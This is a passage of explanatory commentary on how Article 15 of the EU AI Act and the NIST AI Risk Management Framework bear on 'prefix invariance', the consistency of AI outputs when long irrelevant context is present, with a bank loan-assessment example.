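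These duties do not apply yet. An amendment to the Act postponed them to December 2027 for systems used in listed areas, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A long context window does not by itself make an ordinary chatbot high-risk.

Article 15 does not mention prefix invariance or set a test or tolerance for the effect of irrelevant text. It could still matter to a bank that assesses many loan applications in one conversation, because the bank would struggle to call its system consistent if identical applications got different decisions. But a provider could report an accurate average score in the instructions without revealing such differences, so the article's effect depends largely on how regulators interpret consistency and how technical standards define it.

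The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists "valid and reliable" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI and treats it as the basis for the others. It defines a reliable system as one that performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. The framework does not mention prefix invariance, but an organisation can include long inputs among those conditions. If the organisation's agents regularly work with 500,000 tokens of history, a test on short prompts would not establish that they are reliable in actual use.
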